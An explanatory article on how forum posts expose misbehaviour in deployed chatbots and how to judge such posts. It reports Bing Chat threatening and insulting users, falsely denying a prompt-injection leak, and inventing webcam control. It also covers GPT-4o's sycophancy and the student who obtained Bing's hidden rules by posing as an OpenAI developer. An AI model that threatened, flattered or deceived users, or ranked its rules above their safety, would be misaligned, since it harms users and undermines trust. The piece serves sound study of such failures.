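# User forums as early detectors of misbehavior in deployed AI models

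## What a forum post can show about a deployed chatbot

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Developers test these models before release and monitor them afterwards, but most of what a model does happens in private conversations with users. A forum report is a public post in which a user describes or shows something a deployed model did. Several times since late 2022, such posts have been the first public sign of misbehavior, meaning conduct that the developer did not intend or that users should not have to expect. Examples include hostility, flattery and an unexplained loss of quality.

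Many of these posts appear on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. Users of Microsoft's Bing Chat gathered on r/bing, and users of Claude on r/ClaudeAI. r/ChatGPT appeared on December 1, 2022, the day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers 137,154 posts from the subreddit's first three years, with a median of 107 a day, excluding deleted and very short posts. ChatGPT now has a billion users a week, so the people who post on the forum are a very small share of its users, and they are not a representative sample.

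### The parts that shape an answer

Several parts together produce the answers that people attribute to "ChatGPT" or "Claude." The developer can change any part without changing the name on the screen.

A developer can train a model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), and release the result under the old name. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case from August 2026, when paying users got a retuned GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chat while the GPT-5.6 Sol behind OpenAI's Work and Codex products stayed the same. Two people could then post opposite accounts of "GPT-5.6 Sol" on the same day and both be right. OpenAI announced that update, but some changes are silent, meaning that they affect a deployed product's answers and the developer does not announce them to users. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model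 flatter people, began as a silent change. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not proactively announced the update.

Before the user types anything, the model has usually received a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user rarely sees. Claude's apps put one at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic revises it from time to time. For current models, the company publishes a single version, which according to Anthropic's *System prompts* applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The revisions also don't apply to the Claude API, which programmers use to send requests directly to the model, so anyone who tries to reproduce an app user's complaint through the API is testing a different setup.

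The harness is the software around the model that manages its tools, settings and context (the text it works from). In March 2026, Anthropic lowered a default setting in Claude Code, its programming tool, so that the model reasoned less before answering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, although the underlying model had not changed.

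A chatbot's answer depends partly on information from the user. Users can write custom instructions once, and ChatGPT applies them to every chat. Its memory can also draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The same question from two accounts may therefore reach the model alongside quite different text. Developers also change these features. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced Claude's daily memory summary with separate entries that the model reads and rewrites during a conversation.

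Routing means sending a request to one of several models without the user choosing which. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that could move single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model in the middle of a chat. Subscribers noticed, and one quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained the test in a statement that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. The Decoder reported that in 2026 automatic switching from the quick "Instant" tier to the slower "Thinking" tier became an optional setting. Menu labels can still mislead users about which model is answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, "Latest" means GPT-6.2 in the new menu and GPT-6 in the older one, and subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their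 weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance drop automatically to a GPT-5.6 model.

The serving software, which runs the weights on the company's machines, can also spoil the output of a sound model. InfoQ (2025) reported that in late August 2025 a server misconfiguration corrupted answers from three Claude models, two for about four days and the third for about nine. Anthropic attributed the complaints of that period to infrastructure bugs alone.

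Even when none of this changes, the same prompt can produce different answers because the software picks each next word fragment partly at random, a process called sampling. A user who asks again and gets a normal reply has not shown that anyone fixed the problem.

### What a post contains and leaves out

A typical post has a title, a few lines of complaint or astonishment, and a screenshot, a pasted extract or a link to the conversation. The writer often asks whether anyone else has seen the same thing, but usually doesn't say precisely what they were using. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about chatbots and extracted some 505,000 mentions of models. Of those mentions, 41.5% identified only the provider, and 7.6% gave the full version, down to the size or capability tier. Even a full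 version name can cover two different models, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

A link to the conversation is better evidence than a screenshot because it shows more of what led up to the striking response, but it still omits some context. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, people who open a shared link do not see the sharer's custom instructions. They also do not see which memories the answer drew on, and even the list of sources available to the sharer may be incomplete. OpenAI explains that how much of the chat a link includes depends on where in ChatGPT the user created it. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes Claude's links as snapshots of the chat without the files that the user attached. So if a chatbot lavishly praises a user's business plan in a shared chat, a reader may be unable to tell whether the user had earlier instructed it to be encouraging about everything.

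### Occurrence, frequency and change

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a job application, and the chatbot calls the applicant a fraud. The user posts the conversation under the title "It's started insulting people". The conversation supports only the claim that the chatbot produced this output. In the title, "people" implies that this happens often and "started" implies that it is new, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

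One genuine transcript can establish that a chatbot insulted a user, provided it is complete enough to show that the user did not ask for the insult or set it up. No number of polite answers to other people can refute this. But the transcript shows only that some combination of weights, prompt, memory and other factors produced that reply at least once, and the part responsible can seldom be identified from the transcript alone.

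Forum posts can't show how often a chatbot misbehaves, because they don't reveal the total number of conversations or users from which the reported cases arose. Twenty posts about insults might be all the cases there were, or they might come from 20,000 insulted users of whom one in a thousand posted. Dai and colleagues write that posts reflect what users feel is "worth posting about". Novelty and strong feeling both make users more likely to post. Measuring frequency requires counting the behavior in conversations collected without regard to whether it occurred in them. Developers have such records, but outsiders mostly do not.

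A claim that a chatbot's behavior changed needs evidence from before and after the supposed change. Ideally, someone ran the same prompts under the same settings both times, and repeated them often enough that random variation in sampling could not explain the difference. A developer's dated record of a relevant change can help, though it leaves open whether that change produced the behavior. A single transcript cannot show how the chatbot would have responded earlier. A rise in posts is not enough on its own either, because more people may be using the product, or one popular post may have sent hundreds of readers back through their old chats. A fall in posts can also mislead. Posts on r/ChatGPT about applications such as programming declined over the three years that Dai and colleagues studied, and one explanation they suggest is that such use had become too routine to mention.

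A reader can accept a forum post's transcript of a chatbot insulting a user and still reject a title that presents the behavior as common or new. The behavior might be real, but extremely rare and as old as the product.

### Why users find what testers miss

Much of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose the insult turns up in one conversation in 100,000, and the developer tries 1,000 test conversations that resemble real ones. Each test has a 0.99999 chance of passing without an insult, so the chance that all of them do is

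$$0.99999^{1000} \approx 0.99.$$

If a chatbot insults the user in one of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of finding no insults. Over 100 million conversations with the public, the expected number of insults is 1,000. If one insulted user in a hundred posts about it, a forum gets ten reports. The developer would need about 300,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one insult. A test of 1,000 conversations that finds none is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300,000 insults in 100 million conversations.

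The scale in the example is plausible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behavior, and reports many queries for which this was above zero but below 1%. An overall rate of one in 100,000 can arise in two ways. If every conversation carries the same tiny risk, the insulted applicant could repeat the prompt all week and never see the insult again. If a handful of unusual prompts draw the insult nearly every time, anyone who copies one of them will probably see it too. The expected total is the same, but a reader who tries the prompt once will reach opposite conclusions in the two cases.

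Developers can use a small test to forecast risk across many more queries. Jones and colleagues measured each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behavior in question. They fitted a curve to how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries, then extended it. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method works only for behaviors someone has already defined, and it assumes that the test queries are drawn from the same mix as real use.

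Users can also catch faults that tests miss because their conversations may run for days, draw on personal histories stored in memory, and serve purposes that no tester planned for. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) when it released the GPT-4o update. It said afterwards that it had not been focusing on how many people now turned to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In the spring of 2026, a bug in Claude Code affected sessions that had been left idle for more than an hour, which is ordinary in everyday use but easy to leave out of a test. Once the user came back, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic said that neither its staff's own use of the tool nor its evaluations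 initially reproduced the problems that users were reporting.

Users are not generally better than deliberate testers at finding failures. Someone who coaxes dangerous chemical instructions out of a model has little reason to tell a forum, so deliberate testing is likely to find more failures of that kind.

### What counts as early

A forum report is early if it appears before the developer publicly acknowledges the behavior. Public acknowledgment is the reference point because outsiders can date it, for example from a status page. The incident log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) has entries timed to the minute, including one on September 12 in which the company reported finding the causes and one on September 17 that links to its technical account. A report's lead time should be measured to the first notice, because measuring to the later explanation would make every report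 look earlier than it was.

Outsiders usually can't tell what a developer knew privately. Dai and colleagues ran a monitoring method over old r/ChatGPT posts and found that, on October 29, 2024, it would have flagged growing use of the chatbot for therapy, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect on its users. But OpenAI had published a short passage on emotional reliance as a possible concern in August 2024, and a year later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been tracking the matter "for the past year or so". Dai and colleagues decline to make any claim about what OpenAI knew internally. Sometimes a company later discloses what it knew. In its April 2026 account of the Claude Code faults, Anthropic said it had begun investigating users' reports in early March, weeks before it could explain what had gone wrong.

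## Reading individual transcripts: Bing Chat in 2022 and 2023

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023. It ran on an OpenAI model and could search the web while composing an answer. Within a week of the launch, users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened people, sometimes under the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for an earlier version. The posts most people remember appeared on r/bing, but the oldest known complaint of this kind was posted on a Microsoft-run website almost eleven weeks before the launch.

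### Complaints on Microsoft's support forum

On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot “Sidney” is misbehaving". In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) recounts that Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) quoted another reply, in which the chatbot dismissed Gupta's feedback with the words "I am perfect and superior".

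Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* points out that Gupta was also hostile, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. Other users added their experiences to the thread. One, on December 5, had argued with the chatbot about who owned Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought that October. According to Futurism, the chatbot maintained that Parag Agrawal was still the chief executive and accused the user of spreading disinformation.

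Neither Fortune, where Mollman's article appeared, nor Futurism could confirm that the transcripts were genuine, but their early date is some evidence that they were. In November 2022, a forger would have had no famous Sydney transcripts to imitate. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago*, the forum's edit history showed no changes since the original posting dates.

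### The launch and the hidden instructions

Microsoft (2023) opened Bing Chat on February 7 as a limited preview with a waiting list, and promised to extend it to millions of people in the coming weeks. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to print its system prompt. He used prompt injection, typing text that leads a model to disregard its developer's instructions. On February 9 Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, told the chatbot that he was a developer at OpenAI and asked it for "the full Sydney document". It printed the prompt again, and he posted the result on Twitter.

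The document told the chatbot not to disclose the name Sydney, to keep its rules confidential, and to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". A language model can invent plausible rules as easily as it can recite real ones, so the output alone was weak evidence that these rules were real. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, found the text more credible because several people had obtained effectively the same text with different prompts. Microsoft confirmed to a reporter on February 14 that the rules were genuine, according to The Verge's *These are Microsoft’s Bing AI secret rules*. The confirmation did not establish that every line of every copy in circulation was accurate.

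Von Hagen then asked Bing Chat what it thought of him. The chatbot searched the web, found his tweets about its rules and called him a potential threat. He also asked whether protecting its rules mattered more to it than not harming him. It answered that its rules were more important, but that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first".

### Three posts on r/bing

A user called Curious_Evolver posted the best-known conversation under the title "the customer service of the new bing chat is amazing". Curious_Evolver had asked where Avatar was showing that day, then specified the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had been in cinemas since December 2022. Bing Chat answered that the film was not out yet. Asked for the date, it correctly gave February 12, 2023. When the user pointed out that 2022 was therefore in the past, it changed the year to 2022 and kept insisting on it. It suggested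 that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. Its replies then became hostile, including "You are wasting my time and yours" and "You have not been a good user". In its last reply, it asked the user to apologize, drop the argument or start again "with a better attitude". The hidden instructions required it to suggest the user's next message after every reply, and one of the suggestion buttons here offered a ready-made apology.

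This post showed that an ordinary search question from a user who stayed civil throughout could end with Bing Chat accusing the user and demanding an apology. One conversation could not show how often this happened or whether the behavior had changed, and the post's sarcastic title made no claim about either. The post also did not establish the cause. According to the hidden instructions, the model's internal knowledge ended in 2021, which may explain why it treated the film as unreleased, but not why it contradicted a date it had just given correctly.

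On February 13 a user called mirobin described asking Bing Chat to read an Ars Technica article about the prompt injection attacks on it. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the chatbot as saying that it did not use "prompt-based learning" and had an architecture "immune to such attacks". Both students' results contradicted this, and Microsoft's confirmation came a day later. The post showed that Bing Chat could deny a true report about itself even when given the report to read. Because mirobin had identified the article, other people could repeat the test, and Ars Technica did so and got the same behavior.

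The exchange with mirobin does not show why the model made the denial. The instruction to keep the rules confidential might have led the model to dispute any account of a leak. Or the model, having learned from a great deal of fiction, might have responded the way a cornered machine usually does in a story. The transcript fits both explanations, but each would need a different fix.

A third user, Alfred_Chicken, asked Bing Chat whether it thought it was sentient. Bing Chat first argued that it was sentient but could not prove it, then repeated "I am" and "I am not" for many lines. GadgetGuy's *Bing subreddit in meltdown over hilarious AI chat responses* called this "the equivalent of an existential crisis in AI form". The screenshot shows only that a question about sentience could send a search product into a loop. It isn't evidence for or against sentience, since a model trained on human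 writing can produce "I am" or "I am not" in either case. The screenshot also doesn't show how much conversation came before the answer, which matters because Microsoft soon reported that long chats could make Bing Chat repetitive.

### Spontaneous and provoked answers

Of these three users, only Curious_Evolver did nothing to invite a strange reply. Mirobin confronted the chatbot with a report of its own weakness, and Alfred_Chicken asked about its nature. A single conversation can also contain both spontaneous and prompted behavior. Willison reproduces another Reddit post, by a user called yaosio, who asked Bing Chat to recall their previous session. It claimed that it could, displayed an empty box, and then produced several anxious sentences about lost memories. Yaosio then asked how this made it feel, and it answered "sad and scared". That answer was prompted by a direct question, but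 the false claim and the first anxious sentences were spontaneous.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had the most famous conversation, which lasted two hours. He invited confessions by discussing psychology with the chatbot and asking about its inner desires. It went on to declare, without being asked, that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other. Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023) quotes his conclusion that he now worried less about factual errors than about the technology learning "how to influence human users". The transcript partly supports his concern, because it shows the chatbot producing manipulative sentences, but a single conversation cannot show that the system was learning which sentences worked.

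Provoked answers are still evidence of what the product could do. Microsoft had offered Bing Chat to the public, who were bound to ask it about itself. GadgetGuy noted that pushing its limits was one of the first things new users tried. A provocation also explains only part of a reply. Von Hagen's question raised the subject of harm, but he did not ask the chatbot to call him a threat. If a user asks for a villain's speech and gets one, readers learn very little from the post. They should therefore compare the request with the reply and treat whatever goes beyond the request as the product's contribution.

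That comparison can't show that ordinary users received such replies. A transcript can also be genuine even if the chatbot's statements in it are false. When a reporter at The Verge asked for gossip about Microsoft, Bing Chat claimed to have controlled its developers' webcams. The exchange is good evidence that Bing Chat would invent such a story, but not that it had access to anyone's webcam.

### Microsoft's explanation and the limits on chats

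Microsoft first acknowledged the problem on February 15 in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing Chat could become repetitive or give answers outside "our designed tone". It said this happened because a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone in which people addressed it. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would not run into it.

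Two days later the company limited chats to five turns per session and 50 turns per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. Microsoft announced the limits in *The new Bing & Edge*, a second post in the series, where it also told users to clear the context at the end of each session. Bing Chat also began to cut off questions about its feelings or about Sydney. Within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 chats per day, and later allowed much longer sessions.

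Ten days from launch to a working restriction is quick, and the explanation accounts for much of the behavior. Roose's conversation was very long, which fits the first reason. Gupta swore at the chatbot and was insulted in return, which fits the second. Curious_Evolver's case fits less well. Willison's account includes twelve of the user's messages, and the chatbot's accusation of wasting time comes in reply to the eighth. He gives only highlights, so the true count may be higher, but the trouble seems to have begun well before the fifteenth question. The chatbot repeated the user's phrase "trust me on this one" almost immediately, but the user showed no hostility for it to copy.

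Von Hagen's exchange fits the explanation worst. Bing Chat opened its reply with a greeting and introduced itself as Bing, an introduction the leaked rules allowed only at the beginning of a conversation. So the threat was probably in its first answer, which neither a long context nor a hostile tone could have caused. A limit of five turns would not have prevented it. In Curious_Evolver's case, the limit would probably have ended the chat before the insults, but after the false claims about the film and the year. OnMSFT described new complaints of rudeness in the spring of 2023, while the limits were in place.

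Outsiders also looked for an explanation in how Microsoft had built the product. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's judgments of which answers were better. Willison suspected that Microsoft had instead relied on written instructions, such as the one to be entertaining. Gwern Branwen, a writer whose comment Daring Fireball quotes, guessed that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that had been hastily trained further on sample dialogues. He was right about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. But nobody could have confirmed either theory from the transcripts alone.

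Microsoft never published the rate of hostile conversations. It reported that 71% of users gave the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, but that figure doesn't separate hostile chats from ordinary ones about holidays or recipes. It also reported that about 1% of chats, or 10,000 in every million, had 50 or more messages. However, Microsoft said the trouble started at 15 questions, and it did not report what share of chats got that far. Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge*, posted a month after the launch, mentions more than a million preview users, but to calculate a rate, outsiders would also need the number of conversations and a count of the hostile ones. *Bing Unbound* fairly points out that chatbots give harmless answers the vast majority of the time and that commentary focuses on the exceptions, but it gives no figure for Bing Chat either.

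### Whether Reddit was first

| Date | Where | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| November 23, 2022 | Microsoft's support forum | Gupta's complaint about insults from "Sidney" |
| February 8–9, 2023 | Twitter | The hidden instructions, from Liu and von Hagen |
| February 12–13 | r/bing | Curious_Evolver's and mirobin's conversations |
| February 14 | The Verge | Microsoft's confirmation that the instructions were genuine |
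| February 14 | Twitter | Bing Chat's threat against von Hagen |
| February 15 | Microsoft's blog | The first acknowledgment of the problem with tone |
| February 17 | Microsoft's blog | The limit of five turns per session |
| February 20 | Mastodon | A link to the complaint of November 2022 |

Reddit users supplied the first widely read evidence that someone who only wanted a cinema listing could end up in a quarrel with Bing Chat, and they gathered many such conversations in one place. Others had already reported the chatbot's hostility and its hidden instructions. The Reddit posts appeared about three days before Microsoft's acknowledgment, while Gupta's appeared 84 days before it, on a forum that almost nobody was watching for this purpose. Journalists reported the basic discovery later but did things that forum users could not easily do. The Verge got an answer from Microsoft, Ars Technica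 repeated mirobin's test, and Roose's front-page story reached people who had never seen r/bing.

The early thread became news only because readers passed it on. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the mapping firm Nomic, posted about it on Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. The scientist Gary Marcus writes in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* that he received a tip, suspected a hoax and traced the link back to Microsoft's own site. A comment below his article links to an older thread, from 2021, about a Bing chatbot called Sydney. That thread shows that the name was public by then, but is not by itself evidence of misbehavior.

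Gupta's complaint may not be an early report about Bing Chat, because Gupta might have used a different model with a similar fault. In February 2023 Microsoft described Sydney as a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. But in June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4 (Roose, 2024). Microsoft first denied using any OpenAI model in that test. After the report was published, it confirmed a small test that "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. Nobody has shown which model wrote the replies to Gupta, but the link to Bing Chat is closer than Microsoft's 2023 statement implied.

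### Why the 2022 complaints produced no visible response

*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes the one answer from Microsoft in the thread. A support representative was not sure she understood the post and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" Microsoft had not publicized the test, and she seems not to have known that the chatbot existed. Another user wrote that someone should remove the bot or fix it completely. Gupta and the others had apparently not reached the people building the chatbot.

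The product team also seems to have missed the complaints. On February 19, 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Schmidt posted the old thread the next day, and Parakhin later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases. He said the team had focused on accuracy, security and the usual categories of harmful content. A chatbot insulting a user while insisting on its answer about who owns Twitter doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Digital Trends took Gupta's threats to report the chatbot as a sign that Microsoft was aware of the problem, but Gupta made those threats to the chatbot itself, and there is no evidence that it passed them on.

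If Kokotajlo's account is right, some people with authority over the release knew about Bing's strange behavior before the public did. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to review major new models before release. He told Roose that the board learned of the India test through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and that it then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* summarizes a later Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot too early.

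Microsoft confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand and said that the test received approval later. The statement Roose quotes does not mention the reports of strange behavior, so it is unclear whether they included Gupta's thread or came through another channel. After Roose's own conversation with Sydney, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott may well be right, but Microsoft had already released Sydney to users in India, and users there had described the problem in writing.

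## Checking that a posted conversation is genuine and repeating it

Reporters who wrote about Deepa Gupta's complaint had only the text Gupta had pasted into a support forum, and could not confirm that it was genuine. Readers of a new post can often learn more by looking for a link to the conversation, working out what the link or image leaves out, finding out which product gave the answer and when, and then seeing whether anyone else gets the same result.

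### Links and screenshots

A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can fake one in a minute. Web browsers include tools for changing the text of a page on one's own screen, and a screenshot of the altered page looks just like a real one. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above its search results, to everyone in the United States, and people soon shared bizarre examples. Google's post *AI Overviews* reported "a very large number of faked screenshots", some with supposed advice about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant. The company said those answers had never appeared. But it admitted that other strange answers were real, including one about how many rocks to eat and one that recommended glue to make cheese stick to pizza, so readers could not have picked out the fakes by how absurd they were.

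Some fakes contain technical mistakes. In June 2024 a post on X appeared to show an error message from a Russian troll account that had run out of credit for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) explains that the message could not have come from OpenAI's models, because its code was not valid JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs, and gave the wrong model name. The original post had five reposts and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further and reached Reddit. Tracing an image back to where it first appeared is useful because copies may have lost the details that expose it as a fake. The absence of mistakes is only weak evidence that an image is genuine, since a careful forger would avoid them.

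A link to the conversation on the developer's site is much harder to fake than a screenshot because the developer's servers supply the text. Opening the link and confirming that the address belongs to the developer rules out an edited picture, but the user may still have chosen a misleading part of the chat. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link can be limited to a single response. Google explains on its help pages that users of its chatbot, Gemini, can likewise share either one prompt with its response or the entire chat.

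The conversation behind a link can also change or disappear. The owner of a personal ChatGPT account can update a shared conversation to include later messages, or delete the link. Google deletes Gemini's public links after six months by default. Anyone who may need the evidence later should save a copy on the day they find it.

A missing link to the conversation isn't evidence that a post is forged. On ChatGPT's business plans, only members of the same workspace can open a shared conversation, and Anthropic doesn't let members of its Team and Enterprise plans create public links. Someone who has told a chatbot about an illness may also prefer to post a screenshot cropped to two lines rather than share the whole conversation.

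### Missing messages and hidden instructions

In September 2024 a Reddit user called SentuBill posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT seemed to have started a conversation. The opening message was "How was your first week at high school?" When SentuBill asked whether ChatGPT had messaged first, the reply was yes. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It’s Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users* reports that some publications said they had confirmed the exchange by looking at its log on ChatGPT's website, but that Benjamin de Kraker, an AI developer, then showed he could stage a very similar log.

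His method needed no image editing, and ChatGPT wrote every word attributed to it. He set a custom instruction telling ChatGPT to ask a particular question in reply to his first message. After ChatGPT asked it, he deleted his message, which left the question at the top of the chat. As Lifehacker's *Was ChatGPT Really Starting Conversations With Users?* points out, a shared link to such a chat makes it look as if ChatGPT wrote first.

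OpenAI then said that it had fixed a fault in which ChatGPT tried to answer messages that had failed to send properly and appeared blank. ChatGPT either gave a generic response or drew on its memory of the user. SentuBill had probably hidden nothing, since the missing message would have been blank to SentuBill too, and the question about high school probably came from memory. Another Reddit user described being asked about health symptoms mentioned a week earlier, which fits the same fault. The people who guessed that OpenAI was testing a feature for starting conversations were wrong, although the screenshot was probably authentic. OpenAI's statement confirmed the fault but did not establish that this particular screenshot was honest.

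A user who has forgotten an old custom instruction can post a misleading image by accident. A prankster could produce an identical image on purpose, so the image alone can't show the user's intent. Readers can reasonably ask what came before the reply and whether memory or custom instructions were on. The answers help, but outsiders can't fully verify them, because a user can change the settings before photographing them. OpenAI includes custom instructions in the file that users get when they export their data, but a user could edit that file too. Gemini users can create "Gems", versions of the chatbot with custom instructions, and a shared chat shows the Gem's name but includes its instructions only if the user agrees.

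Outsiders can try the prompt on a new account with no memory or custom instructions. If the behavior appears there, hidden instructions are not needed to produce it, but if it doesn't, they are one of several possible explanations.

### The product, the model and the date

Over the last weekend of November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped with an error message and ended the chat. By Tuesday it could write the name again, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, though several other names still caused the error. Willison (2024) noted that the problem affected the ChatGPT apps but not OpenAI's API. Someone who tested the name on Wednesday, or through the API on any day, would have got a normal answer and might have concluded that the original posts were fake.

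A post should therefore include the app or service used, the model shown in the menu, and the date of the conversation. These details can expose a contradiction, such as a date before the model came out, but they can't authenticate a post by themselves because a forger can look up a plausible model and date. They mainly help other people know what to test.

Asking the chatbot what happened doesn't supply the missing details. A model usually has no access to records of what the software around it did, so its explanations are guesses. After the repair, ChatGPT's response to The Independent listed "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" as possible causes of the error. Its response to a reporter from another newspaper was that it could normally mention any name, as The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) recounts.

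### Getting the same result independently

Anyone could reproduce the David Mayer fault in seconds while it lasted. For 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, a reporter got the error by typing the name, and again by asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Because the New York Times had cited work by both men in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the reporter also tried the names of other writers cited in the suit. None of them caused an error, which was evidence against the lawsuit as an explanation.

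These tests showed what ChatGPT did but not why. Users discussed the name in five threads on r/conspiracy, where many believed it referred to an heir of the Rothschild banking family. Other users suspected a request under European privacy law. OpenAI later told The New York Times that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, and declined to say more. The users who suspected a privacy request were closer, but they could not have confirmed the cause by repeating the error.

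The fault behind SentuBill's screenshot was harder to reproduce because it depended on a message failing to send. Other users had seen similar behavior but could not easily trigger it.

Gemini's abusive message to a student in November 2024 was even harder to check. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of aging adults when it told him that he was "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die." According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, some people on Reddit and elsewhere suspected that a user had planted the response or altered the output. Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke it. Google told CBS News that the response violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. Someone who later asked Gemini the same homework questions would most likely have got ordinary answers, and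 could not have known whether that was due to Google's fix or to chance.

Google's confirmation establishes that Gemini produced the message, and it is much better evidence of this than any attempt to repeat the conversation. The company called the response "non-sensical" but did not explain what caused it, and it did not answer CBS News's questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply. The claim that Reddy did not provoke the message therefore rests mainly on his own account.

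A repetition is independent only if someone else gets the result in their own conversation, so copies of the same screenshot add no evidence. Even a real repetition shows only that the product can behave this way, and the first poster may still have faked their screenshot. If the chatbot can search the web, the tester should also check whether it has found the original thread, because reading about its own supposed behavior changes the conditions of the test. Bing Chat, for example, looked up what Marvin von Hagen had posted about it before it called him a threat.

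### How much a few attempts can show

Suppose a reader pastes a prompt from a forum post into 20 new chats and sees the reported behavior in three of them. The observed rate is 15%, but the true rate for that prompt could be quite different. The simplest textbook formula gives a 95% interval from just below zero to 31%, and a rate below zero is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. It contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of attempts and $z = 1.96$ the value for 95% confidence, its two ends are

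$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.15$ and $n = 20$ this becomes

$$\frac{0.246 \pm 0.184}{1.192},$$

or about 5% to 36%. The reader has good evidence that the prompt draws out the behavior more often than once in a hundred tries. Twenty attempts are too few to tell whether it does so one time in 15 or one time in three.

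If the reader tries 30 times and never sees the behavior, the true rate could still be nearly one in ten. For a true rate of $p$, the chance of 30 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 9.5%. (The Wilson formula puts the limit slightly higher, at 11%, because it allows for error in both directions.) The table gives the same limit for other numbers of attempts, and the chance that a tester would see nothing if the true rate were 1%.

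| Attempts, all without the behavior | Highest true rate still compatible | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

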